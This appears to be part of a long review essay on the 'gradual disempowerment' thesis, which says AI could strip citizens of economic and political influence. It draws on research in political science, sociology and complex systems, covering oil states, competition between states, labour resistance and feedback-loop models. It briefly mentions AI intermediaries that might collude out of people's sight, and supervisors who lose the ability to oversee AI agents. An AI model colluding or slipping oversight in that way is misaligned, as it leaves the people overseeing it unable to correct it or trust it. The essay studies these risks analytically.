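Rentier states, whose governments can get rich from resources such as oil without much help from their citizens, are the closest available test. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that states that relied more on oil were less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. Other mineral exports had a similar effect. Using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997, he compared each state's democracy score, on a scale from 0 to 10, with its fuel exports as a share of GDP five years earlier. He controlled for income, the earlier level of democracy, the Muslim share of the population and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

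Ross found tentative support for three mechanisms. Oil governments kept people quiet with low taxes and generous spending, they spent more on their security forces, and their populations were slower to move into the industrial and service jobs in which people acquire skills and learn to organise. Kulveit and his co-authors mostly use the first two. The third may matter as much, because AI could remove people from those jobs in countries that industrialised long ago.

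A later article by Ross, *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (2004), refines the first mechanism. Governments became more democratic when taxes were high relative to the services people received, but high taxes alone did not have this effect. A government that funded good services from AI profits would face little of this pressure to become more democratic.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the whole finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Countries that depend on oil differ from other countries in many ways, and some of those differences might explain both the dependence and the dictatorship. For instance, a weak state that can't collect taxes has little choice but to rely on oil revenue. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared countries with their own past, using data that went back to 1800 for some of them. They also asked how each oil producer would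 have developed if it had followed the same path as its neighbours without oil. They found that growing reliance on resources did not make countries more authoritarian, and in many of their tests it was associated with more democracy.

Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), using the same data. Until the 1970s foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalised the industry and kept the money. Andersen and Ross found that oil made a transition to democracy less likely only after this change. In the same year Anar Ahmadov's *Oil, Democracy, and Context* combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found an overall negative link between oil and democracy, though its strength varied considerably by region.

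Researchers still dispute the causes, but the evidence favours the fairly narrow claim that oil money has helped dictators stay in power since the 1970s. There is much less evidence that it brings down established democracies. Norway, for example, was a democracy when it found oil and still is. The finding about democracies is more relevant to people who live in one today, and the only obvious explanation for it in Duvenaud's account is that Norway still needs its people for nearly everything besides oil.

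Oil states also complicate the idea that rulers treat people well only when they need them. Qatar gives its citizens free schooling and health care, no income tax and, for many, a government job, but very little say in how the country is run. Their position resembles what Kulveit and his co-authors call relative disempowerment, in which people are comfortable but have little influence. Migrants do most of the work in Qatar, and the economy would stop without them, yet they have fewer rights than the citizens. The government can replace any one of them, and employers have long had great power over their right to stay. Rentier states are therefore better evidence about how much influence people have when rulers don't need them than about how well they are treated.

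### From oil to intelligence

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, is named after the resource curse, the tendency of resource-rich countries to be badly governed. Like Kulveit and his co-authors, Drago and Laine draw a comparison with oil states, and they add that companies would also lose their reason to invest in people. They cite Norway as evidence that good institutions can prevent the curse. They propose averting AI catastrophes without concentrating control, spreading AI that makes ordinary people more productive, and strengthening democratic institutions.

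The analogy with oil states is right about incentives, but AI differs from oil in important ways, and in one respect it looks worse. Oil states still hire engineers, officials and soldiers, and they sell their oil to countries full of workers and consumers. An economy run by AGI might not need people at home or abroad, and no oil state has been in that position.

The analogy with oil may also point to the wrong danger, because governments usually own oil in the ground, whereas private companies own most advanced AI. Andersen and Ross's result suggests that ownership is crucial, since oil strengthened dictators once the state, rather than a foreign company, received the profits. If AI companies kept most of their profits, a government might depend on a handful of firms rather than its citizens. Citizens would still have less influence, but the closest precedent would be a country dominated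 by a foreign mining company, a case that scholars of the rentier state have studied less.

The timing also differs. Most countries that became oil dictatorships had never been stable democracies. AI would arrive in countries where citizens could use courts, parties and free newspapers to secure a share of the profits while they still had leverage. How long they would have is uncertain. Oil fields take years to develop, and a government can foresee the revenue, but Korinek and Suh's wage models include cases in which labour loses its value within a few years.

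### When competition works against citizens

Oil states also have rivals that still need their own people, and these rivals set much of the standard for how a successful state behaves. If AI removed this need for every state at once, competition might push them all to treat their citizens worse.

Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, made this argument at a workshop on life after AGI in July 2025, presenting joint work with Allan Dafoe. The fuller version, *Anarchy as Architect*, appeared in International Studies Quarterly in 2024. In international relations, "anarchy" means the absence of any authority above states that could protect them from one another.

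Schaeffer's (2025) notes, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, outline the argument from a talk. A society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes, so competition selects among institutions over time, as evolution selects among organisms. If a new technology gives an advantage to institutions that limit welfare, those institutions will spread, even if the technology looks harmless. Schaeffer, who attended the talk, couldn't decide whether it was "full of platitudes" or clearly wrong.

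The premises are close to truisms, but the conclusion is useful because it fits Duvenaud's optimistic history and his pessimistic forecast into one theory. Competition favoured whatever made states strong. For a time that included educated citizens with rights, but competition never favoured democracy for its own sake. The difficult questions are how strong the competition is and which institutions AI would favour.

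Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, gave 80,000 Hours an example of how strong pressure from other states can be. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan kept foreigners out for more than two centuries and, as he tells it, brought gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns. Historians dispute how far the country really gave up firearms. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon, and within about 15 years a new government had begun to modernise rapidly. Japan had been free to choose its own way of life only until stronger states interfered, and Wiblin pointed out that even this freedom depended on Japan being an island.

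Later events in Japan support both halves of MacInnes's argument. The new government introduced compulsory schooling in 1872 and conscription in 1873. A parliament opened in 1890, and all adult men gained the vote in 1925. In the 1930s the same pursuit of national strength helped the military take control.

Competition between states may be weaker today. Conquest has rarely eliminated a state since 1945. Dafoe agrees that military competition has declined, but he argues that it still has an effect because leaders who fear falling behind reform before anyone attacks them. The evidence for this is mixed. Åsblad (2022), in *Danger all Along*, studied the world's autocracies from 1960 to 2009 and found that only some dictators respond to a foreign threat by building a stronger state. Many are more afraid of rivals at home. Dictators who share power with other elites have less to fear from them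 and respond more ambitiously. AI could change this, since an automated army has no ambitious generals. A dictator could then strengthen the state without sharing power.

### A game with two states

Liam Patell of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, spoke next at the workshop and answered MacInnes directly. He used evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when successful ones survive or attract imitators, to argue that under certain conditions competing states can settle into an equilibrium that preserves their citizens' welfare. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* gives one such condition, that only two states are competing.

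A textbook game, simpler than an evolutionary model, illustrates why the number of states could matter. Each year the governments of states A and B each choose whether to protect their citizens' welfare or to cut it and spend the savings on competing. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B protects welfare | B cuts welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A protects welfare | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
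| A cuts welfare | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single year each government does better by cutting, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. The result can change if they play every year. Suppose that each protects welfare for as long as the other does and cuts for good after the first betrayal. A government that cuts then gains one point this year and loses two in every later year. Let δ be the weight it gives to next year compared with this one. Protecting welfare is worthwhile if

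3 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + δ,

which means that δ must be at least 1/3. Even a fairly impatient government would keep to the bargain.

The bargain depends on each state noticing what the other does. If retaliation takes n years, the bargain holds only if δ^n is at least 1/3, where δ is the annual discount factor. With δ at 0.9, that allows a delay of up to ten years, but if one state could win the contest during the delay, retaliation would come too late. Retaliation is also harder to target when there are more than two states. If a third state cuts welfare, the other two can punish it only by cutting welfare too, which harms their own citizens and may start a conflict between them.

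The assumption about payoffs is the least secure. Both governments prefer a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 1, so they must value something that they lose when both cut welfare. If they cared only about being ahead of each other, mutual protection and mutual cuts would both count as a draw. A government that cut first would get ahead for a year and never fall behind afterwards, so the threat of retaliation would not deter it. Two states could preserve their citizens' welfare if their rulers still wanted to, but part of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis is that rulers would stop wanting to.

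Reducing the number of states further does not solve the problem either. The economists Levine and Modica (2013) modelled societies that compete through conflict and found that one powerful state tends to dominate. In their example the dominant state is extractive, with high taxes, well-paid officials and low welfare, because the institutions that win conflicts are not the ones that make people best off.

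### Cases, measures and commitments

Political scientists already record measures of power such as voting rights, repression, the size of armies and the sources of government revenue. In OECD countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions provide about half of all tax revenue. If that share fell steadily while revenue from AI companies rose, governments would be losing one of their reasons to listen to citizens, and researchers could see this long before anyone lost the vote.

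Political scientists can also judge remedies. Whoever pays a basic income can stop once people have no way to enforce it, and Acemoglu and Robinson identified the same weakness in the promises of nineteenth-century elites. Duvenaud adds that a fixed fund would set recipients against each other, since more for one group would mean less for another, though he concedes that people might persuade the government to enlarge it. A political scientist would therefore ask how large the payments were and who could punish a government that stopped them.

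Political science is weaker on technology. Much research on democratisation treats technology as an outside shock and studies how politics responds. This hides a loop in the argument, in which competition makes states adopt AI and AI then changes how they compete. One exception is Helen Milner and Sondre Solstad's *Technological change and the international system*, which examined two centuries of data and found that states adopt new technology faster when no small group of powers dominates the world. That lends some indirect support to Patell, because a world with only two great powers might rush less. Dafoe also warned 80,000 Hours that researchers' methods tend to determine their conclusions. Those who study decisions up close usually conclude that people choose their technologies, while those who study centuries of data usually conclude that people have little choice.

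The most serious gap is that there is no full precedent for a state that no longer needs its citizens, so every estimate extrapolates from states that needed somewhat fewer workers and soldiers. But political scientists can study whole groups that lost their function. Duvenaud's example is the English aristocracy, which had land and political connections when industry began to create new wealth, but missed most of it. The House of Lords lost its veto over most legislation in 1911, but many aristocratic families kept their houses and estates. The Russian aristocracy lost nearly everything within a few years of 1917. Researchers could compare the two to study what protects people who own property but no longer do anything that others need.

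## Sociology: the objection that the scenario leaves out conflict and resistance

People who are losing influence may fight to keep it. Sociologists study how people come to see a change as a threat, how they organise against it, and why they often don't. The fullest sociological critique of gradual disempowerment is an August 2026 paper by Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences. He argues that people would notice what was happening and resist, and that their resistance could change how AI develops.

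### Is the scenario technologically determinist?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adjusts to it. A weaker version accepts that society also influences technology, but holds that technology has the greater influence. Jedlička finds this view in the work of Kulveit and colleagues and in a related scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI add up until society collapses. His main evidence is their feedback loops. He says every loop in both scenarios makes the danger worse, as when AI companies spend their profits on winning favourable laws and then earn more, and neither scenario has a loop in which the danger provokes a reaction that reduces it.

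He prefers a metaphor from Alex Roland, a historian of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

This objection is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to develop "cultural antibodies" to propaganda bots and artificial romantic partners, as they slowly did to spam, and they propose laws and social norms that would limit what AI may do. But they doubt that these reactions would be fast or strong enough. Competition also drives their scenario, rather than any logic of technology itself. Anyone may refuse a technology, as Roland argues, but a company or country that refuses may lose to one that doesn't.

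Allan Dafoe made this argument about competition in a 2015 paper on technological determinism. Jedlička cites the paper for its definition of determinism but does not answer the argument. To refute the scenario, Jedlička would need to show that resistance can withstand competition, which is harder than showing that people have choices.

### Five ways society could change the course of AI

The first mechanism Jedlička adds is interpretation. People respond to what they believe is happening, and their response can make the belief come true. If enough customers think a healthy bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Attitudes to AI could turn just as suddenly, with little connection to what AI was doing. When a company lays people off, for example, he thinks whether the public blames AI matters more than whether AI was the cause.

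The second mechanism is mobilisation. Beliefs have political effects when people organise around them. Jedlička imagines "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or autonomy to AI. He also expects "AI-loyalists" to mobilise against them, defending the industry because their incomes depend on it. He thinks workers displaced by AI may organise better than those displaced by earlier machines, because many of them are skilled professionals.

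Path dependence means that early decisions limit later ones. A British law of 1846 set the width of railway tracks, and the same width later replaced more than twenty others in the United States, helped by the Union's victory in the Civil War. AI companies are now making similar decisions about which texts to train models on and whether to let anyone download the models. These decisions may be hard to reverse once other people have built on them.

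Jedlička also expects political regimes to diverge. The European Union has strong labour protections and strict AI laws, the Chinese Communist Party controls both companies and public debate, and the United States gives its companies more freedom. AI would spread at different speeds under each, so he doubts disempowerment would be the same everywhere.

His last mechanism is psychological. People become attached to AI systems that seem responsive. He cites a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and used them for comfort when their mothers were away. But people also show reactance, an urge to restore a freedom they feel someone is taking from them. A robot carer might therefore make some children loyal and others rebellious.

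Several of these mechanisms could make disempowerment worse. People might defend the AI systems they love, the loyalists might win, and an early decision might fix a bad arrangement in place. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect a less smooth future, but it could still end with people having no influence.

### The social singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI starts to improve so quickly that people can no longer foresee what will follow. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for an abrupt change in society that happens because people expect that point to arrive. The reaction has to be strong enough to redirect the development or use of AI, which excludes protests and slow regulation. It could come before the technology exists and might even prevent it, which would make the prediction of a technological singularity self-defeating.

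This is the most useful idea in his paper because it concerns when workers organise. In Korinek and Suh's models, wages can keep rising until shortly before they collapse, so workers who waited for their pay to fall would start to organise just as employers stopped needing them. Acting on a forecast would let them organise while a strike would still hurt employers.

Jedlička defines a social singularity by its effect, which weakens the idea. If a movement against AI fails, it was not a social singularity, so no failure can count against the theory. He also accepts that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a revolt interrupts them, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the people in power. He acknowledges that his framework is not a complete predictive model.

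This vagueness is defensible, because it is hard to predict from people's opinions whether they will act together. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a crowd of 100 people, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. One person needs nobody else, the next needs one other, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and soon all 100 are rioting. But if the person who needed one other is replaced by someone who needs two, the first person starts and nobody joins. The two crowds have almost the same opinions, so a survey would be unlikely to reveal which was about to riot.

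Granovetter's example also counts against the objection. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to use AI to predict unrest and shut it down before it puts any real pressure on them, and in Granovetter's first crowd the police would need to stop only one person to do this.

### Resistance needs leverage

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and answer "Not necessarily." They expect states to gain new power over culture, which could make it harder for people to coordinate. Strikes and boycotts would also lose their leverage as employers and companies stopped needing people, so people might resist and still fail.

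Skill and organisation do not guarantee leverage. In 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike. They were highly trained and had a union, but President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. Rebuilding the workforce took years, but the strikers lost because supervisors, military controllers and non-striking colleagues kept enough planes flying in the meantime.

Resistance has also sometimes succeeded. Jedlička mentions the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots that began in 1830, when farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. He concedes that such revolts often had only a brief direct impact. This was true of the Luddites, since the government sent troops against them and the machines spread anyway.

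The Swing rioters achieved more than he suggests. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose history of the riots he cites, considered them the most effective machine-breakers of the century, because threshing machines did not return on the old scale. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that the riots also increased support for parliamentary reform in nearby places in the 1831 election. But labour was so cheap that many farmers lost little by giving up the machines.

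Europe's rejection of genetically modified crops followed a similar pattern. From the late 1990s, campaigners persuaded shoppers to avoid them, supermarkets removed them from their products, and farmers in the European Union have grown very few since. Shoppers had leverage because they could spend their money elsewhere. Europe also gave up fairly little by refusing the crops, and could still import modified soya to feed its animals, whereas a country that refused AGI would give up much more.

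The best-known labour dispute over AI so far is the 2023 strike by the Writers Guild of America, the union of American film and television writers. It lasted 148 days, and the actors' union joined partway through. The studios agreed that they would not treat AI output as a writer's work or make writers use AI, and that they would tell writers when material came from AI. The agreement did not ban AI, and it left open whether studios could train AI on scripts. The writers changed how studios could use AI, but at a time when no AI system could write a good series without them.

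### What opponents of data centres have won

Residents who oppose data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, have leverage that does not depend on their jobs, because a data centre needs land, electricity and usually a local permit.

In October 2025 Microsoft dropped its plan for a data centre in Caledonia, a village in Wisconsin, after residents objected. It was already building in neighbouring Mount Pleasant. The village board there approved its plans for 15 more data centres in January 2026. The same month, with opposition growing in many American towns, Microsoft promised to pay enough for its electricity that its data centres would not raise residents' bills. It also said it would not ask for reductions in local property taxes.

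The people of Caledonia stopped one project, and opponents across the country helped win better terms for others, but this did not stop Microsoft from expanding a few miles away. The concessions also concern bills and taxes, so a town can secure cheap electricity and still have no influence over what the computers do. To affect that, opponents would have to coordinate across many towns or persuade a national government to act for them.

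### Observations that could settle the dispute

Tracking what protesters win and how long they keep it would be more informative than counting protests. Both sides can accept that people will protest, so the count will not show which side is right.

| What to follow | Result that would favour Jedlička | Result that would favour Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Union agreements that limit AI | They survive renewal as AI improves | Employers drop them once AI can do the work |
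| Strikes | Results depend mainly on how well workers organise | Well-organised workers also lose once AI can replace them |
| Campaigns against data centres | Total construction slows, or the public gains a say in how companies use AI | Construction moves to more willing places |
| Countries that restrict AI | Other countries copy them | They relax the rules to keep up with rivals |

The strikes would be the cleanest test of the argument about leverage. Researchers could compare unions of similar size and wealth in occupations that AI can replace to different degrees. If the unions in the most replaceable occupations won strikes as often as the others, that would count against the argument.

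Kulveit and colleagues already address the last row. They describe limits on AI as stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more reason companies have to evade it. They also warn that a country that limits AI on its own may fall behind. They still think stopgaps may be worth having while people look for a more lasting solution, so the two sides disagree more about how long limits will work than about what to do now.

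### Who has leverage at work?

*Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (EconoTimes, October 2026) connected the argument about disempowerment to a study of more than 20 companies by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The article called the disempowerment argument a scenario and described the workplace evidence as narrower.

The study, Armstrong and Shah's *Humans in the Loop* (2026), examines how generative AI could lead to better jobs. Between 2023 and 2025, their group interviewed people at companies in four areas: healthcare and life sciences; retail; manufacturing; and finance, insurance and property. It also met with more than 50 companies and other organisations.

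The most consistent finding was that people moved from doing a task to supervising it. Doctors who used to write replies to patients could edit AI drafts instead, and lawyers checked clauses that AI had picked out of long documents. Armstrong and Shah found no consistent effect on how much skill the work required. Some companies used AI so that less experienced staff could do a job, while others needed as much expertise as before, or more. Employers had a lot of freedom to choose how they used AI, which supports the case against technological determinism.

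The study is limited as evidence here because most of the companies were large and well established, and one of the two funders was Google, which sells AI. MIT Sloan's *10 levers for shaping generative AI that truly improves worker performance*, a summary of the research, lists executives, managers and employees among the people interviewed. The original report adds that the interviewees were often managers rather than the frontline workers whose jobs had changed. The researchers compared the interviews with a large survey of workers, but that survey dates from late 2023 and can't confirm what managers said about later tools.

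Supervising a machine can give someone a lot of power or very little. Armstrong and Shah contrast operators in nuclear power, who have interesting and well-paid jobs, with people who watch over factory machines and often earn less. The argument about leverage depends on whether the company could keep running if its supervisors walked out, which the study did not examine. EconoTimes also describes an August 2026 paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, who warn that people may pay less attention after many requests to approve an AI agent's actions, and that long reliance on automation may erode the skills needed to supervise it. Supervisors who approved everything would have little leverage, because the company would hardly need them.

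Some smaller findings concern informal power. One financial company worried that its teams were collaborating less as they used more AI. Many companies wanted AI to answer questions that employees would otherwise have asked a colleague in the cafeteria. This saves time, but employees also learn in such conversations that others share their complaints. Without these conversations, they may find it harder to organise.

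Shop staff at a large retailer had an AI assistant on their tablets for questions about products and stock, but some also asked it about their insecurities at work and problems in their team. Armstrong and Shah see this as a way for workers to tell managers things they might never have said otherwise. It could also let managers discover discontent before the staff have discussed it with each other.

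Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) points to another obstacle. The company's researchers conducted 66 interviews at 58 businesses that use its AI model, Claude, and heard about few layoffs but reduced hiring. People who are laid off together know each other and know whom to blame, but someone who never gets an interview has no colleagues to strike with and may not suspect that AI was involved. If companies mostly replace people by not hiring them, the mobilisation that Jedlička expects may come late or not at all. This evidence comes from an AI company's interviews with its own customers, so other researchers should check it, ideally by asking people who are looking for work.

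### What sociologists can contribute

Sociologists can explain why people with the same grievance revolt in one place and stay quiet in another, which the models of wages and voting leave out. They can also find power that does not appear in official statistics, such as a nurse's ability to ignore a bad instruction or a team's habit of covering for each other. This helps them judge remedies. If a law required a human to approve every important decision, for example, an observer who spent a month in the office could tell whether that person ever rejected one.

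Sociologists can also measure conflict. Charles Tilly, whose account of state-building Kulveit and colleagues use, catalogued more than 8,000 public gatherings in Britain between 1758 and 1834 at which people made claims on others. Such a catalogue can show how protest changes over decades. It is much less useful for predicting when the next wave will come because, as in Granovetter's crowd, small differences in people's willingness to join can decide whether protest spreads. Sociologists can therefore give a government little help in estimating how many years it has to act.

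Sociologists usually assume that people will keep the means to resist. Most of what they know about protest comes from societies in which workers could stop production and soldiers could disobey. Jedlička relies on the same history. He warns that AI could disrupt society's self-correction in unprecedented ways, but he does not work out which of his mechanisms would still operate if people were no longer needed.

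Few sociologists have written about gradual disempowerment. Even research close to their subject often appears under another discipline's name. Nathan Wilmers, the first author of the Anthropic study, trained as a sociologist, but the company published it through its economics team. Sociologists who want a larger role could start with a catalogue like Tilly's, but of disputes over AI. It would record who protested, how easily AI could replace them, what they won, and whether they still had it five years later.

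## Complex-systems science: feedback between AI, culture and institutions

Kulveit and colleagues expect lost wages to reduce people's influence over the state, and they expect a less responsive state to do less about lost wages. Economists and political scientists each study one side of this feedback loop, while complex-systems scientists study the whole loop because their subject is how interacting parts produce a system's behaviour. They come mainly from physics, mathematics and ecology.

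A shallow lake illustrates most of the vocabulary of complex-systems science. Fertiliser washes off nearby farms for years while the water stays clear. Eventually enough algae grow to block the light, the plants on the lake bed die, and the mud their roots held in place releases nutrients that feed more algae. This is a positive feedback loop. The tipping point is the level of fertiliser at which the loop takes over, and beyond it the lake can turn murky quickly. Lock-in means that farmers who then cut their fertiliser back to last year's level won't get the clear water back, because the plants that kept it clear have gone.

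### Two stable systems can be unstable together

A small illustration with invented numbers shows how much can depend on the connections. Suppose people have lost some economic influence, E, and some political influence, P. Each year they win back 30% of each loss, so 70% carries over. A fraction b of each loss also spills into the other system, as when people with less money have less effect on policy:

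next year's E = 0.7E + bP

next year's P = 0.7P + bE.

Adding the two lines shows that the total loss is multiplied by 0.7 + b each year. The losses fade if b is 0.2, which gives a factor of 0.9, but grow if b is 0.4, which gives a factor of 1.1, even though either system would recover on its own. The table starts with a loss of 10 in the economy and none in politics.

| Year | Economic loss (b = 0.2) | Total loss (b = 0.2) | Economic loss (b = 0.4) | Total loss (b = 0.4) |
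|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 8.1 | 6.5 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 13.0 | 25.9 |

An economist who tracked only economic influence would see the loss fall from 10 to 7 in the first year in both cases. With the stronger spillover, the economic loss doesn't start to rise until the third year, when the political loss is almost as large. Studying two systems may not be enough. Adding culture, with the same carry-over and spillovers, changes the factor to 0.7 + 2b, so a spillover of 0.2, which lets losses shrink with two systems, makes them grow by 10% a year.

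In this example, if the spillover from the economy to politics is c and the spillover back is d, the growth factor is 0.7 plus the square root of c × d. Losses therefore fade as long as c × d is below 0.09. They fade even if one link is as strong as 0.8, provided the other is only 0.1. A society might therefore be safe without protecting every system if it weakened one link enough. For instance, an income that governments could not withdraw would weaken the link from political losses to economic ones.

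Nobody has measured these fractions, and real losses would level off because people can't lose more influence than they have. But verbal accounts of the process make assumptions about the same quantities. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), for example, describes a cascade much like the one Kulveit and colleagues expect, in effect assuming that the spillovers are strong.

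### A loop between chatbots and their users

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models one feedback loop in detail and looks for it in real data. The loop is between people and language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train a model on what people write, people pick up some of the opinions it gives them, and developers train the next model on what those people then write.

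In the mathematical version, a group of people try to estimate an unknown number. Each receives fresh but imperfect evidence every round and consults an AI that has learned from everyone's estimates. The users treat the AI as an independent source, although its answer already contains their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. Let M be the number of users, λ₁ the weight that the AI gives to each user's opinion, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the AI's. The group locks in to a false answer if

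M × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

Below the threshold, people converge on the truth. When Qiu and colleagues set the product at 1.1, every simulated group became confident of a wrong answer. New evidence arrived at a steady rate, but the group's unjustified confidence grew exponentially and soon outweighed it. As in the two-system example, the outcome depends on whether the loop's growth factor is above or below one.

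With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in, which Qiu and colleagues consider a fairly weak condition. The condition looks much stronger if the AI gives each user less weight as the number of users grows. If it gave each of 100 users a weight of 0.01, they would lock in only if they trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people discount the opinions of large groups in this way. They also mention forces that their model leaves out, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that do not come from human opinion.

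They then simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played 100 people whose opinions were taken from a Reddit forum and covered questions such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which summarised all their opinions. On all four topics, the group ended up near one extreme. On one topic, opinions started in two opposed camps but had gathered around 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 after 200 rounds.

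This shows that the loop can work, but the instructions told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and nobody received new evidence. One model also played every part, and results can differ between models. In the simulated social network in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026), a feed that ranked posts by votes made the final posts more alike with both sizes of model, but it did not consistently suppress minority views across models. The paper concludes that claims about human platforms need evidence from people.

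Qiu and colleagues studied WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They extracted more than five million concepts from it and arranged them in a tree, with general ideas at the top and specific ones at the bottom. They measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be in the tree. Their main tests used the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

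They expected the diversity of what users wrote to fall over time. It did among GPT-4 users, but on the main measure it rose among GPT-3.5 users. They also expected the trend to turn downwards whenever a new version of a model replaced an old one. On the main measure it did so at all three changes they could test, though other measures were less consistent for one of them. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed towards a loss of diversity after new versions, but only two results were statistically significant.

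Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version might answer political questions more cautiously, whatever its developers trained it on. An AI company could test the explanation by randomly assigning users to different versions, and outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Even then, a loss of diversity would not show that people had lost influence, because citizens who had come to agree on a policy might find it easier to make their government adopt it.

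It is also unclear whether personalised chatbots would help. In the model from *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), writing stayed most diverse when the AI learned mainly from each writer separately, and least diverse when it learned from all writers together. Qiu and colleagues had already argued that personalisation only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. Both could be right, since a society can contain many different opinions without anyone ever changing their mind.

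### When AI adds to culture

*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes AI as changing how ideas vary, how people pass them on and which ones survive. The effects could be good or bad. AI intermediaries might help people find new ways to cooperate, or they might collude in ways people struggle to notice.

Michael Muthukrishna of the London School of Economics emphasises what AI can discover. According to Baillie Gifford's *AI isn’t coming for your job. It’s coming for your mind* (2026), he sees AI as a fourth system of learning, alongside genetic evolution, which takes many generations, cultural evolution, which takes centuries, and individual learning, which takes a lifetime. He says AI searches the whole record of human culture for patterns that the other three would miss. Baillie Gifford invests in AI companies, but most of its article warns of what people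 lose by relying on AI.

The standard example is the game of Go, where people studied the strategies of the AI system AlphaGo after it defeated the best players in 2016 and 2017, and played better as a result. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) adds that chess grandmasters have used ideas extracted from an AI system after seeing only a few examples, but it describes games as a rare case so far. *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026), from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, summarises a study which found that, under some conditions, people can adopt a machine's strategies and keep them as lasting knowledge.

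AI may help each person while narrowing the range of what a group produces. Baillie Gifford cites a review of 28 studies in which people working with AI had better ideas than people working alone, but their ideas were much more alike. Keeping people involved seems to reduce the effect. In experiments cited by *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), where groups revised stories in turn, AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AI systems kept a better balance between creativity and diversity.

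Culture's need for human originality could give people some of the leverage that other kinds of automation take away. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann et al., 2026) cites research linking reduced variety to worse AI models, which gives developers a reason to want original human work. The paper simulates people using AI to complement their own work or to substitute for it, and examines when widespread use would slow innovation. But even if culture continues to need human originality, a few thousand people might be enough to supply it.

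### Small harms and lost resilience

The work on cultural lock-in concerns a society that settles into a state it can't leave. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) focuses more on societal collapse. It contrasts a sudden disaster caused by a superintelligent machine with an accumulation of smaller harms, each of which makes society less able to recover from the next. Eventually, a shock that society could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

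Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Unstable markets crash, people primed by old disinformation riot during the blackout, and governments occupied with domestic problems cannot coordinate a response. Some of the conflicts that follow become large wars.

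The idea implies that harms usually treated as separate problems should be watched together. Regulators who each cover one kind of harm could all report acceptable levels while the combination became dangerous. Kasirzadeh therefore proposes a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share data, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI.

Her answers to two objections are less convincing. The first objection is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the spread of COVID-19. But connections also help people respond to a crisis, and researchers developed COVID-19 vaccines within a year. The second objection is that accumulating harms are too complicated to predict. She replies that a realistic account has to be complicated, and that monitoring could look for thresholds and warning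 signs. This would be a good answer if the methods existed, but she leaves the thresholds, simulations and signals to future research.

### Looking for early warnings

Ecologists and climate scientists have been developing such signals for about two decades. A stable system returns to normal after a small disturbance, but it returns more slowly near some kinds of tipping point. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) explains this effect, which is called critical slowing down. As recovery slows, each measurement resembles the previous one more closely, so autocorrelation, the correlation between successive measurements, rises. The system also swings more widely, because new disturbances arrive before it has recovered from the old ones.

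The two-system example behaves in this way if random shocks hit it every year. The autocorrelation of the total loss equals the growth factor, 0.7 + b. Call this φ and the variance of the yearly shocks σ². The variance of the total loss is then

σ²/(1 − φ²).

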